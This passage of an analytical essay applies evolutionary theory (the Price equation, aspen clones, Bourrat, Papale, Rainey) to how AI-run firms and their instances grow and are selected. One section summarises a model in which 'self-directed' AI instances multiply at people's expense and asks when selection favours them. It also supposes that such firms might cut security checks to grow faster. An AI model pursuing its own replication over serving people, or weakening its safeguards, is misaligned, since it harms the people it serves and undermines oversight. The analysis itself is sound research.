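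A scores 1 in the count of firms only because it still exists. If we count only new firms, A has none and B has three. Like hydrilla, A then has a fitness of zero despite its rapid spread. Measuring computing power, the closest equivalent of biomass, can give yet another result. If B had also tripled the computing power that each of its instances uses to reason, its total would have risen twelvefold, compared with eightfold for A.

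| What we count | A multiplies by | B multiplies by | A's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Firms, including survivors | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| New firms only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Computing power, if B triples its use per instance | 8 | 12 | 2/5 |

The number of instances equals the number of firms times their average size, so the multipliers for instances and firms differ only when average size changes. B had four times as many firms of the same size, so both of its multipliers are 4. A had the same number of firms at eight times the size, so its multiplier is 8 for instances and 1 for firms.

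According to Bourrat, Okasha thinks that the appropriate measure of fitness changes as a group becomes more of an individual. When members first begin to cooperate, the group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Later the group has its own offspring, but their number is still proportional to how well the members do. Once the group is fully an individual, the number is no longer proportional. In humans, for example, having more cells doesn't mean having more children. Under this scheme, we should count instances when a firm is a loose collection of them and count firms when it is tightly integrated. A and B don't fit neatly into the sequence, because their offspring counts are already not proportional to how well their instances do, and we aren't told how integrated the firms are.

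### Checking both counts with the Price equation

Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, describe the Price equation as a mathematical version of the conditions for natural selection. One way to write it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a unit's value for the trait, w is the number of later units that descend from it, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when units with more of the trait leave more descendants. It equals the average of wz minus w̄ times the average of z. The last term covers any difference in the trait between units and their own descendants, averaged so that units with more descendants count for more.

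Let z be 1 for a firm that expands by enlarging itself, as A does, and 0 for one that expands by founding other firms, as B does. The average of z at the start is 1/2. Assume that a firm's descendants expand the same way it does, so the last term is zero.

- **Counting instances:** w is 8 for A and 4 for B, with an average of 6. The average of w times z is 4. The covariance is 4 − (6 × ½) = 1, and dividing by 6 gives a change of +0.167.
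- **Counting firms:** w is 1 for A and 4 for B, with an average of 2.5. The average of w times z is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 − (2.5 × ½) = −0.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a change of −0.3.

These match the shifts from 1/2 to 2/3 and from 1/2 to 1/5. The equation holds in both cases, so it can't help us choose between them.

A version of the equation for groups splits the total change into selection between groups and selection within them. All the instances within each firm have the same value of z, so there is no selection on this trait within either A or B. Selection between firms is therefore +0.167, the whole change, if we count instances, but −0.3 if we count firms. Anyone who claims that competition among AI-run firms favours big ones needs to specify which of these figures they mean.

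Shelton and Michod also warn that the equation can show selection between groups even when the groups have no effect. If fast deer escape predators more often, a herd that happens to have many fast deer will do better than a herd of slow ones, even if only each deer's own speed matters. Shelton and Michod call such herds pseudo-groups. Likewise, A's instances might have multiplied because each was good at its job, even if the firm's organisation contributed nothing.

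Contextual analysis is meant to separate the two causes by estimating how much a member's success depends on its own trait and how much on its group's average. It can't separate them for A and B, because every instance's trait equals its firm's average. Shelton and Michod faced this problem with algae whose colonies consist of identical cells, and they ask instead how well a cell would have done on its own. A similar test for A could run some of its instances separately, each with its own budget. If they earned enough to multiply as fast as they do within A, A would be close to a pseudo-group.

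### What a count of firms or instances leaves out

In Clarke's view, botanists who count only genets and botanists who count only ramets make different kinds of mistake. Those who count only genets may make wrong predictions, because selection within a genet can change what it passes on. Genetic differences within a plant can cause wrong predictions even without selection. Suppose 60% of a tree's branches carry one copy of a mutation and the rest carry none. A botanist who tests one of the mutant branches and assumes the tree is uniform will expect half of the tree's eggs and pollen to carry the mutation. If all branches contribute equally, 30% will.

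A full snapshot of an AI-run firm can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of a firm's 100 instances check every invoice twice and half check once. If the careful half doubles to 100 while the careless half grows sixfold to 300, a copy of the firm made then will start with 25% careful instances. An observer who recorded the firm's original habits and then counted only new firms would expect 50%. This change belongs in the last term of the Price equation, which the observer wrongly assumed to be zero.

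Someone who counts only ramets can correctly predict the overall change but misunderstand its cause. Clarke imagines ramets that take resources from shared roots without contributing any. They outgrow their connected neighbours, yet become rarer overall because groups with many of them do badly.

The same could happen among instances that share a firm's memory. Some write useful notes for the others, which takes time, and some only read them. Two firms start with different mixtures:

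| | Note-writers | Readers only | Share who write notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| First firm, after | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| Second firm, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second firm, after | 20 | 120 | about 14% |
| Both together, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both together, after | 260 | 200 | about 57% |

Note-writers become a smaller share of each firm but a larger share of all instances, because the firm with more of them expands much faster. In the two-level Price equation, selection between the firms contributes +0.117 and selection within them −0.052, for a total of +0.065. Writing notes puts an instance at a disadvantage to its colleagues but benefits the firm. An observer who counted instances without recording which firm they belonged to might conclude instead that writing notes benefits the instance, because the average note-writer left 2.6 descendants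 and the average reader left 2.

Clarke concludes that botanists sometimes have to follow several levels at once. She adds that the group whose members affect one another's success need not be the genet. For AI-run firms, that group may be the instances that share a memory or a budget, and these may be only some of the firm's instances.

### Chance, generations and heredity

The example has 1,200 instances but only five firms, and chance matters more in small populations. In the Wright-Fisher model, a standard model in population genetics, each generation is a random draw from the one before. If neither type had any advantage, A's share would typically change by about 1.4 percentage points per generation in a population of 1,200 instances, but by about 18 points in a population of five firms. Chance could therefore decide which type of firm survives, even though it would have little effect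 on the shares among instances.

How much chance matters depends on which things tend to fail together. Suppose every firm has a 20% chance of going bankrupt in a given year, independently of the others. A's line then has a 20% chance of ending that year, while B's line ends only if all four of its firms fail, a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A has twice as many instances as B, but they share one bank balance, so the extra instances don't protect it from bankruptcy. B is safer only against problems that affect firms separately. A fault in the weights its four firms share could stop them all on the same day.

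Chance also affects whether a new trait becomes established. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe J. B. S. Haldane's 1927 result for a rare type that leaves slightly more offspring than its rivals. If its advantage is s, it escapes early extinction with a probability of roughly 2s, assuming that offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance here is about 1. Later work extended this to other distributions, giving roughly 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With a 5% advantage, the probability is about 10% if the variance is 1 and 2.5% if it is 4. The number of new firms each firm founds could easily vary more than the number of copies it adds, if most firms found none and a few found many.

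The length of a generation also depends on the unit. An instance may last an afternoon and a firm decades, so "offspring per generation" covers a different length of time for each. Even among firms, two kinds can leave the same number of offspring per generation but grow at different rates per year. In an example adapted from Smith and colleagues, suppose firms of one kind found new firms at a rate of 0.2 a year and fail at a rate of 0.1 a year. The average firm leaves 0.2/0.1 = 2 offspring in its lifetime, and the population grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year. Firms of another kind found new firms and fail twice as fast. They also leave two offspring each on average, but their population grows at a rate of 0.2 a year. After ten years, one firm of the slower kind will have become about 2.7 firms on average, and one of the faster kind about 7.4.

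Both calculations assume that a new firm can found others immediately. If firms of the slower kind took two years on average to mature, and none failed before then, each would still leave two offspring, but the population would grow at only about 0.074 a year. The time a firm spends growing affects how fast its kind spreads, even when it doesn't change the firm's lifetime number of offspring.

Heritability raises a further problem because, as Godfrey-Smith says, any claim about it requires knowing whether one organism is the parent of another. If every AI-run firm in an economy expanded as A does and none founded another, no firm would have a parent, even if the firms differed greatly and a few took most of the business. Heritability among them would be undefined rather than zero, because a heritability of zero requires offspring that resemble their parents no more than they resemble other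 firms.

Even with both A and B, we can't tell whether differences between parents carry over to the next generation. B's three offspring resemble B, but we would need offspring from at least two parents. Counting instances may not solve the problem either, since an instance started from stored weights has no clear parent among the other instances. We can still calculate the Price equation in such cases, but the result is not evidence that firms inherit anything.

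### Computing power as the unit of selection

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model when natural selection would favour AI systems that benefit people. Their unit is the "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between a few months and a year. An instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle, and a lineage is a set of instances that share a heritable policy, such as a model family.

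This is close to measuring a plant by its biomass. If each of A's instances uses the standard amount of computing power, A's growth from 100 to 800 instances is reproduction in Lo and Zhao's sense. B's founding of three firms matters only through the computing power the new firms use. Lo and Zhao don't discuss how instances are grouped into firms, but part of their argument depends on whether instances act separately or together.

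In each cycle, an instance either serves people, which reduces how much it multiplies, or puts all its resources into multiplying. Lo and Zhao call the first kind aligned and the second self-directed. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights, hits every instance at once. Recovery then depends largely on people, who may prefer to restore the instances that helped them, though a lineage can also have some ability to restore itself.

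In one of their examples, the chance of a shock is 5% per cycle, and helping people costs an instance 10% of its offspring. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves 2 offspring and an aligned one leaves 1.8. In a shock, each aligned instance leaves 1 and each self-directed instance leaves none. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2(1 − 0.1f) in a normal cycle and by f in a shock. Because growth compounds from cycle to cycle, the long-run winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

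0.95 × ln[2(1 − 0.1f)] + 0.05 × ln f

This comes to about 0.558 when every instance is aligned and about 0.575 when half are. A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. Selection therefore favours a half-and-half mixture, in which the aligned instances insure the lineage against shocks.

The mixture is possible only if instances choose independently, so that some help people while others don't. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that independence is only an approximation when several instances act together as parts of a larger system. In an appendix they consider the opposite extreme, where every instance in a lineage takes the same action in a given cycle. The lineage can then no longer reduce its risk by mixing the two actions, and selection favours either complete alignment or none.

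Acting together can raise or lower the favoured share of aligned instances. With the numbers above, it raises the share from 50% to 100%. But if the lineage can also restore itself, one-fifth as effectively as people can restore it, Lo and Zhao's formulas give a favoured share of 31% when instances act independently and 0% when they act together. Across their model, independent instances would keep at least some alignment at some levels of self-restoration that are too high for full alignment to be favoured when instances act together.

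For AI-run firms, this suggests that the way instances are grouped can matter even if we count only computing power. If A's lead agent sets one policy for all 800 instances, A is close to the case where everything acts together. B's four firms could adopt different policies, which could still protect B's line against a shock even though all four run from the same weights. Lo and Zhao apply the model to lineages of AI systems, so applying it to firms extends it.

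The choice of generation also matters. When restoration after shocks is all that people provide, the favoured share of aligned instances can't exceed the chance of a shock divided by the cost of helping. Lo and Zhao note in a footnote that both numbers are per cycle, so the limit depends on the length of a cycle. If a cycle were twice as long, a 5% risk of a shock would become about 9.75%, and the limit would nearly double unless the cost per cycle also rose.

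### Whether one count is right

Smith and colleagues treat offspring per lifetime and growth per year as answers to different questions. Offspring per lifetime, together with the variance in offspring number, gives a rare type's chance of becoming established, while growth per year predicts how common the type will be at a given date. By the same reasoning, a measure of fitness is good enough if it predicts what we want to know.

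Both counts may therefore be acceptable for A and B, but for different purposes. Suppose both continue as before for another period. A grows to 6,400 instances in one firm, and B's line grows to 1,600 instances in sixteen firms. The instance multipliers correctly predict that A will have 80% of the instances, which would be useful to someone planning power stations. The firm multipliers correctly predict that A will be one of seventeen firms, which would be useful to a regulator who has to inspect each firm.

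The counts conflict only when we use them to predict the same thing. Suppose we want to predict A's future share of instances, and a firm becomes unmanageable above 1,000 instances. A would then stop at 1,000 while B's line reached 1,600, so A would have about 38% of the instances instead of 80%. The count of firms from the first period would have better predicted the direction of change, because a line can pass the limit only by founding new firms. Without that limit, the count of instances would have been the better predictor. We can therefore judge measures by how well they predict, but only after we have specified what to predict and learned something about how firms grow.

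Bourrat argues that counting members and counting groups give different fitnesses only because biologists measure them over different periods. He imagines two kinds of many-celled organism. In one, cells specialise late. They double in number each cell generation, and the organism leaves three offspring. In the other, cells specialise early and multiply by only 1.43 per cell generation, but the organism has more body cells to gather resources, grows for longer, and leaves four offspring. Selection on cells seems to favour the late specialisers, while selection on organisms favours the early ones. But if we follow the cells for the organism's whole life, the cell counts are also three and four, so both levels favour the early specialisers.

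The dispute over hydrilla may have the same explanation. Asexual plants can spread faster over a few generations, while sexual ones last longer, so two botanists could disagree about which is fitter because they have different periods in mind.

Bourrat turns the idea into a test in a companion paper, *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*. We compare two types by counting members and then by counting groups, in the same environment over the same period, and check whether both comparisons favour the same type. We can be certain that selection is acting separately at each level only if they favour different types. Bourrat finds it hard to see how this could happen, since groups consist of their members.

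A and B produce this result over the same years, with A ahead by instances (8 to 4) and B ahead by firms (4 to 1). A reasonable conclusion is that the two fitnesses can differ because of group size as well as time. Read literally, the test implies two separate processes of selection, but that seems too strong because only one series of events took place. Both firms started new instances, and B set some of them up as new firms.

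Bourrat could answer that we stopped counting too soon. Suppose A divides into eight firms of 100 whenever it reaches 800 instances. The day before it divides, A has one firm and B has four. The day after, A has eight and B still has four. On both days, A has 800 instances and B has 400. In that case, the two counts conflicted only because we counted firms in the middle of A's life cycle. Bourrat's imaginary organisms avoid this problem because each new one begins as a single cell, so the number of new organisms always equals the number of cells that start them. A bottleneck of fixed width, where every new firm starts with the same number of instances, likewise keeps the two counts proportional.

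But A may never divide. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will have 51,200 instances in one firm after three periods, while B's line will have 6,400 instances in 64 firms. Waiting longer only widens the gap. Bourrat's argument therefore holds for firms that return to roughly the same size in each generation, but not for a firm that can grow without limit and never has offspring.

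## How far growth and survival can do the work of reproduction

Firm A grew from 100 instances to 800 without founding another firm, and it may keep growing this way indefinitely. Several philosophers and economists would still say that selection can favour it, because things that only grow or last can displace things that don't. They are right about displacement, but it is less clear whether growth can also build complicated new traits, as reproduction does. That depends largely on how many separate chances to improve a growing firm has.

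### Bouchard's argument from aspens

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used quaking aspens to argue that fitness is persistence, and that having offspring is only one way to persist. An aspen can take over ground that other species might have used by sending up new trunks instead of making seeds. Bouchard writes that "many aspen trees grow ever larger instead of reproducing" (quoted in Papale 2020, *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*). A grove that has done this for thousands of years looks like an evolutionary success, even if it has left few seedlings. Bouchard applies his account to integrated things, whose parts survive or die together.

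Field evidence suggests that many aspens live this way. According to *Establishment, persistence, and growth of aspen (Populus tremuloides) seedlings*, aspens very rarely establish from seed in the Rocky Mountains, and most clones there probably began hundreds or thousands of years ago. Between the occasional waves of seedlings, selection among these clones can act only through differences in how well they survive and spread.

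Papale agrees that selection can act on things that don't reproduce, but objects that persistence alone can't explain where new traits come from. A population that never multiplies will probably die out before any member has accumulated several improvements. Bouchard could answer that the grove itself improves, because its better trunks spread while others wither. But then the trunks have reproduced in the sense that matters for selection, so the example shows only that a grove can evolve without producing other groves.

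A later defence of Bouchard's idea, *A chemostat model for evolution by persistence*, explicitly connects persistence at one level with reproduction at the level below. A chemostat is a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow while the mixture drains out at the same rate. A strain of bacteria remains in the vessel only if its cells divide fast enough to replace those that drain away. Strains therefore persist for different lengths of time because their cells reproduce at different rates. Likewise, firm A may outlast its rivals because its best divisions keep founding more divisions, in which case reproduction among divisions appears as persistence among firms.

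### The Nuer, the Dinka and the link to novelty

Human groups can also displace one another by growing. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, took much of the land of their neighbours, the Dinka. Kelly's *Nuer Conquest* describes a fourfold increase in Nuer territory between about 1820 and 1890, or roughly 2% a year. *Unto Others* (1998), by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, discusses the case as an example of selection between groups. Nuer social organisation helped them gather larger forces than the Dinka could, and this organisation spread as the Nuer expanded.

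The Nuer also absorbed many Dinka into their families and communities, so Nuer customs could become more common without the Nuer having more children than the Dinka. An AI-run firm could expand in a similar way by buying a rival and giving its own handbook to the rival's instances.

Godfrey-Smith treats the case as marginal because a tribe grew, rather than producing other tribes as it would in a clearer case. He accepts that a persisting group may turn into another kind of group, so persistence is somewhat connected to novelty, but he calls this "a weaker link than the one seen when there is differential reproduction".

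Dennett, reviewing the book, objected that Godfrey-Smith "gives no grounds for this" and asked whether it was true. He compared persisting groups to a university's student body, which keeps some of its character from year to year as some students leave and others arrive. He argued that before life began, networks of chemical reactions could similarly have lasted, grown and changed, making some very unlikely combinations more likely before anything could copy itself. In his reply, Godfrey-Smith concentrates on genes as agents and the role of information in biology, and doesn't answer this objection.

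Godfrey-Smith draws a distinction that helps to answer Dennett's question. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and explains how common each has become. An origin explanation accounts for how a population came to contain variants of a certain kind at all. The spread of customs that the Nuer already had in 1820 needs only a distribution explanation. In these terms, Dennett is asking whether persistence and growth can also contribute much to origin explanations.

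### Aspen stands that changed without seeds

An experiment in Wisconsin shows how quickly growth and survival can change a distribution. In *Growth–Defense Trade-Offs Shape Population Genetic Composition in an Iconic Forest Tree Species*, Cope, Keefover-Ring and colleagues (2021) used 18 small aspen stands planted in 2010. Each stand began with the same 14 genotypes, with four trees of each, spaced half a metre apart. In 2014 the researchers thinned nine of the stands to one tree of each genotype and left the other nine crowded. They then followed the trees from 2015, when the trees were five years old, to 2019.

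Aspen genotypes that grew faster had lower levels of the chemicals that protect their leaves from insects and mammals. This trade-off was about the same in crowded and thinned stands, but slow growth raised the risk of death much more in crowded ones. In the crowded stands, survival over the study ranged from 6.5% for one genotype to 88.2% for another. If those two had started with equal numbers, the second would have finished with more than 13 times as many trees as the first. In the thinned stands, survival ranged from 22% to 100%.

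By the end of the study, fast-growing and poorly defended genotypes dominated the crowded stands. The trees that survived there had started with defence levels 14% below the average for their stands. But the evidence for a change in defences is weaker than for a change in genotypes. Selection for fast growth was clearly stronger in crowded stands than in thinned ones (p = 0.010), but the corresponding difference for defence was borderline (p = 0.053). When Cope and colleagues weighted each tree by trunk size, the average defence level in 2019 did not differ significantly between crowded and thinned stands.

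The changes the researchers measured did not involve reproduction. The trees were too young to produce seeds, and the researchers followed only those they had planted, not new sprouts. A commercial nursery had multiplied each genotype by tissue culture before the experiment began. During the experiment, some trees grew faster than others and some died. Aspens that survive this stage tend to spread vigorously from their roots, so survival matters for later reproduction.

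The experiment supports Bouchard to the extent that selection changed the composition of these stands within five years, before any tree had offspring. But deaths and unequal growth could not add to the 14 genotypes each stand started with, so they could not produce a better genotype than the best of those 14.

### Market shares without births

Economists have a theory of competition that works in the same way. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), modelled industries in which profitable firms invest and expand while unprofitable ones contract. Stanley Metcalfe, another economist, developed this approach using an equation that biologists also use. In a simple form, it is:

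rate of change of a firm's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

The average growth rate weights each firm by its market share. Suppose two insurers each have half of a market. One checks every invoice twice and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, while the other checks once and grows at 10%. The average is 15%, so the careful insurer's share initially rises at 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, it has about 73% of the market.

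There are still two firms, and neither has founded another. The equation works without births because it measures firms by their size, like the count of instances in the earlier comparison of A and B. But the firms must keep their methods. If the two insurers swapped methods every month, neither would have a lasting advantage. Papale describes Bourrat's proposal for such cases, temporal heritability, which measures how well a trait persists in a population, whether its bearers survive or have offspring that resemble them. On this measure, a firm that still checks invoices twice after ten years contributes to heredity even without a parent or offspring.

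The equation also shows why growth alone eventually stops improving an industry. If each firm's growth rate stays fixed, the average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates, again weighted by market share. At the start, that variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. After 50 years, the careful insurer has 99.3% of the market, the variance is about 1/38 of what it was, and the average has almost stopped rising. Checking twice has almost entirely replaced checking once, and nobody has invented a better method.

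Nelson and Winter therefore let the firms in their models search for new routines when profits are poor. An industry can then keep improving without new firms, but how fast it improves depends on how often the existing firms find routines worth keeping.

### Why more firms can improve faster

Multiplication helps complex traits evolve because it creates more places where the next improvement can occur. These traits usually take several steps, many of which are useful only after earlier ones. As Papale notes, the more common a trait is in a population, the more chances further mutations have to build on it.

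Suppose an insurer has found a better way to investigate claims. A second improvement would make the method better still, but it is useless without the first. In each period, every independent site that already has the first improvement has a 1% chance of finding the second. A firm that can change only as a unit is one such site, so it waits 100 periods on average. If it founds 50 firms that inherit the first improvement, the chance that at least one of them finds the second in a given period is:

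1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

The average wait falls to about 2.5 periods. The difference grows over a long series of improvements, because each must spread before many firms can build on it. Suppose an improved firm's line doubles every period, reaching 50 firms in about six. Each step then takes about 8.5 periods, so ten steps take about 85, compared with about 1,000 for a single firm that changed only as a unit.

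This is a reason to call persistence a weaker link, as Godfrey-Smith does. A single thing that persists can accumulate improvements, as Dennett says, but it makes only one attempt at a time. The number of independent attempts also seems, from the figures, to matter more than whether anyone calls them offspring.

### Fifty trials inside one firm

A defender of growth can therefore reply that firm A doesn't need offspring. It could let 50 of its instances work in different ways, keep whatever works and share it with the rest. If the instances search as independently as the 50 firms, and each has the same 1% chance, firm A also has a 39.5% chance of finding the second improvement in each period.

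The firm might even be faster than the population, because it can copy a discovery into every instance's notes without waiting for an improved line to multiply. If spreading a discovery takes one period instead of six, each step takes about 3.5 periods and ten steps take about 35. Growth combined with learning could therefore be faster than reproduction for improvements that a single instance can discover and test.

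But 50 instances are unlikely to amount to 50 independent trials. If they run from the same weights and read the same notes, they will tend to have the same ideas and miss the same possibilities. The chance of success per period falls to 9.6% if they are equivalent to only ten independent searchers, and to 1% if they all do the same thing. Frequent central updates spread discoveries quickly, but they also suppress the differences that selection among instances would need. Fifty separate firms may think alike too, especially if they rent the same model, but no head office regularly standardizes their methods.

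The firm must also recognise an improvement when an instance finds one. If headquarters overlooks half of them, the chance of finding and keeping one falls from 39.5% to 22.2% per period. Headquarters may also mistake a harmful change for an improvement and give it to all 800 instances. In a population of firms, a bad idea may bankrupt the firm that adopts it, but it doesn't automatically spread to the others. Market selection is also imperfect, since a firm with a good method can fail through bad luck.

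Some improvements can't be tested by one instance. Suppose the insurer would do better if it divided computing power equally among its divisions instead of giving more to the profitable ones. This rule applies to the whole firm, so the firm has only one place to try it. It could copy itself completely, run the copy under the new rule and keep whichever version did better. But as long as both versions ran separately, this would be reproduction by fission, even if the owner called it an experiment.

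### Improvement without parents

The trials inside the firm don't require reproduction, even among its parts. Successful divisions might found new ones, but headquarters might instead add a useful method to the shared memory. Later instances would then inherit the method without having parents.

Papale argues that natural selection can work without parents. It needs variation that affects success, and it needs what Papale calls memory, the population's retention of the effects of earlier selection. To build adaptations, the population must also replace the members it loses. Parents can supply both memory and replacements by producing offspring that resemble them, but other processes can too. This view draws on the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, who separated what reproduction does for a population from the relation between a parent and its offspring.

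Papale's example is a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, in which hosts carry many microbes. Hosts with more beneficial microbes multiply more, but the new hosts go into one pool and the microbes into another. Each new host then picks up microbes at random. No combination of host and microbes has one particular parent combination, yet combinations with many beneficial microbes become more common in Roughgarden's simulations.

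An AI-run firm that constantly starts short-lived instances from a common memory is similar in this respect. It replaces the instances that stop, and useful methods can become more common in the notes that new instances start from. If Papale is right, selection could build complex methods inside such a firm even though neither the firm nor its instances reproduced. For this to happen, the methods must vary, and their success must affect which ones stay in the memory. If a manager thinks of a better method and writes it down, the firm has improved by design, possibly without any selection.

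Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, discusses other systems, including microbial communities and tumours, that persist and change without clear reproduction at the relevant level. Biologists still disagree about how much of this to call Darwinian. For an AI-run firm, the practical issue is whether it keeps finding and retaining improvements, which can happen whether or not the process is called Darwinian.

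### Centralised AI and AI that replicates

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey applies a stricter view of persistence to AI. He asks whether humans and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual. One possibility is a powerful AI system, centralised or spread over a network, that coordinates human affairs but does not replicate. It could still improve by learning from feedback and carrying what it learned into later versions through retraining. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which an organism passes on characteristics it acquired during its life.

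Another possibility is a population of AI systems that replicate, vary and pass on their differences. They might begin as independent partners of humans, and the two might come to depend on each other so closely that neither could reproduce successfully alone. Selection could then act on the combination of human and AI. The partners might have conflicting interests, so a stable partnership would need ways to limit conflict.

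Rainey thinks that a centralised system could become dominant by persisting, but that "only reproduction allows cumulative evolution of composite traits". The composites here are combinations of humans and AI, so the claim doesn't apply directly to firms. The closest equivalent is a trait of a whole firm, such as its rule for dividing computing power. A firm that never reproduces could still try one rule after another and keep those that worked. That would be slow cumulative improvement, but arguably not evolution by natural selection, because it doesn't require firms with different rules to compete. Reproduction seems to help greatly in improving such traits, but not to be strictly necessary.

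For methods that individual instances can test, however, the 50 trials inside firm A suggest that a centralised system with enough variety could make improvements faster than a population of separate firms. This is compatible with Rainey's view, because a centralised system can learn and accumulate changes without becoming a reproducing individual.

### Splitting up to spread risk

A firm that learns quickly can still go bankrupt, and what it has learned may be lost with it. Reproduction offers some protection by putting copies in places that can fail separately.

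Suppose each firm has a 10% chance per year of failing for reasons of its own, and there is also a 2% chance per year of a shared failure that would destroy every firm at once. The yearly chance of losing everything is then:

- **One firm:** 1 − (0.9 × 0.98) = 11.8%
- **Four firms:** 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.1⁴) = 2.01%

Nearly all of the remaining risk to the four firms comes from the shared failure. Founding replacements also matters over longer periods, as the chances of having at least one firm left after ten years show.

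| Arrangement | Chance that a firm remains after ten years |
|---|---|
| One firm | 28% |
| Four firms that never found others | 67% |
| Four firms, where survivors replace any failures each year | 82% |

Starting with four firms accounts for the rise from 28% to 67%, and continued reproduction for the further rise to 82%. Adding more firms would barely improve on that, because the chance of avoiding the shared failure for ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

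Splitting a firm up doesn't reduce the average loss. If four equal firms each have a 10% chance of failing in a year, their owner loses a tenth of the business on average, the same as with one large firm that has a 10% chance of failing. The owner is more likely to lose part of the business but less likely to lose all of it. Small firms may also fail more often than large ones. If the four fail independently, all of them failing in the same year is still less likely than the large firm failing, as long as each has less than about a 56% chance of failing, since 0.56⁴ is about 10%.

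A large firm can get some of the same protection without founding others. It could back up its memory, use models from different developers, and keep each division's money and debts separate so that one can fail without ruining the rest. But the more easily the divisions can survive each other's failures, the stronger the case for calling them separate firms.

Growth can also make a shared failure more likely to be fatal. In the Wisconsin experiment, insects ate only about 3.4% of the leaf area, so poorly defended trees lost little by growing fast. In 2021, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an invasive moth ate almost all the leaves in an experimental aspen stand nearby. The researchers expect repeated outbreaks like this to favour forests that balance growth with defence. AI-run firms that compete mainly on growth might likewise cut back on security checks and reserves during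 quiet years. Similarly, the self-directed instances in Lo and Zhao's model multiply fastest until the first shock.
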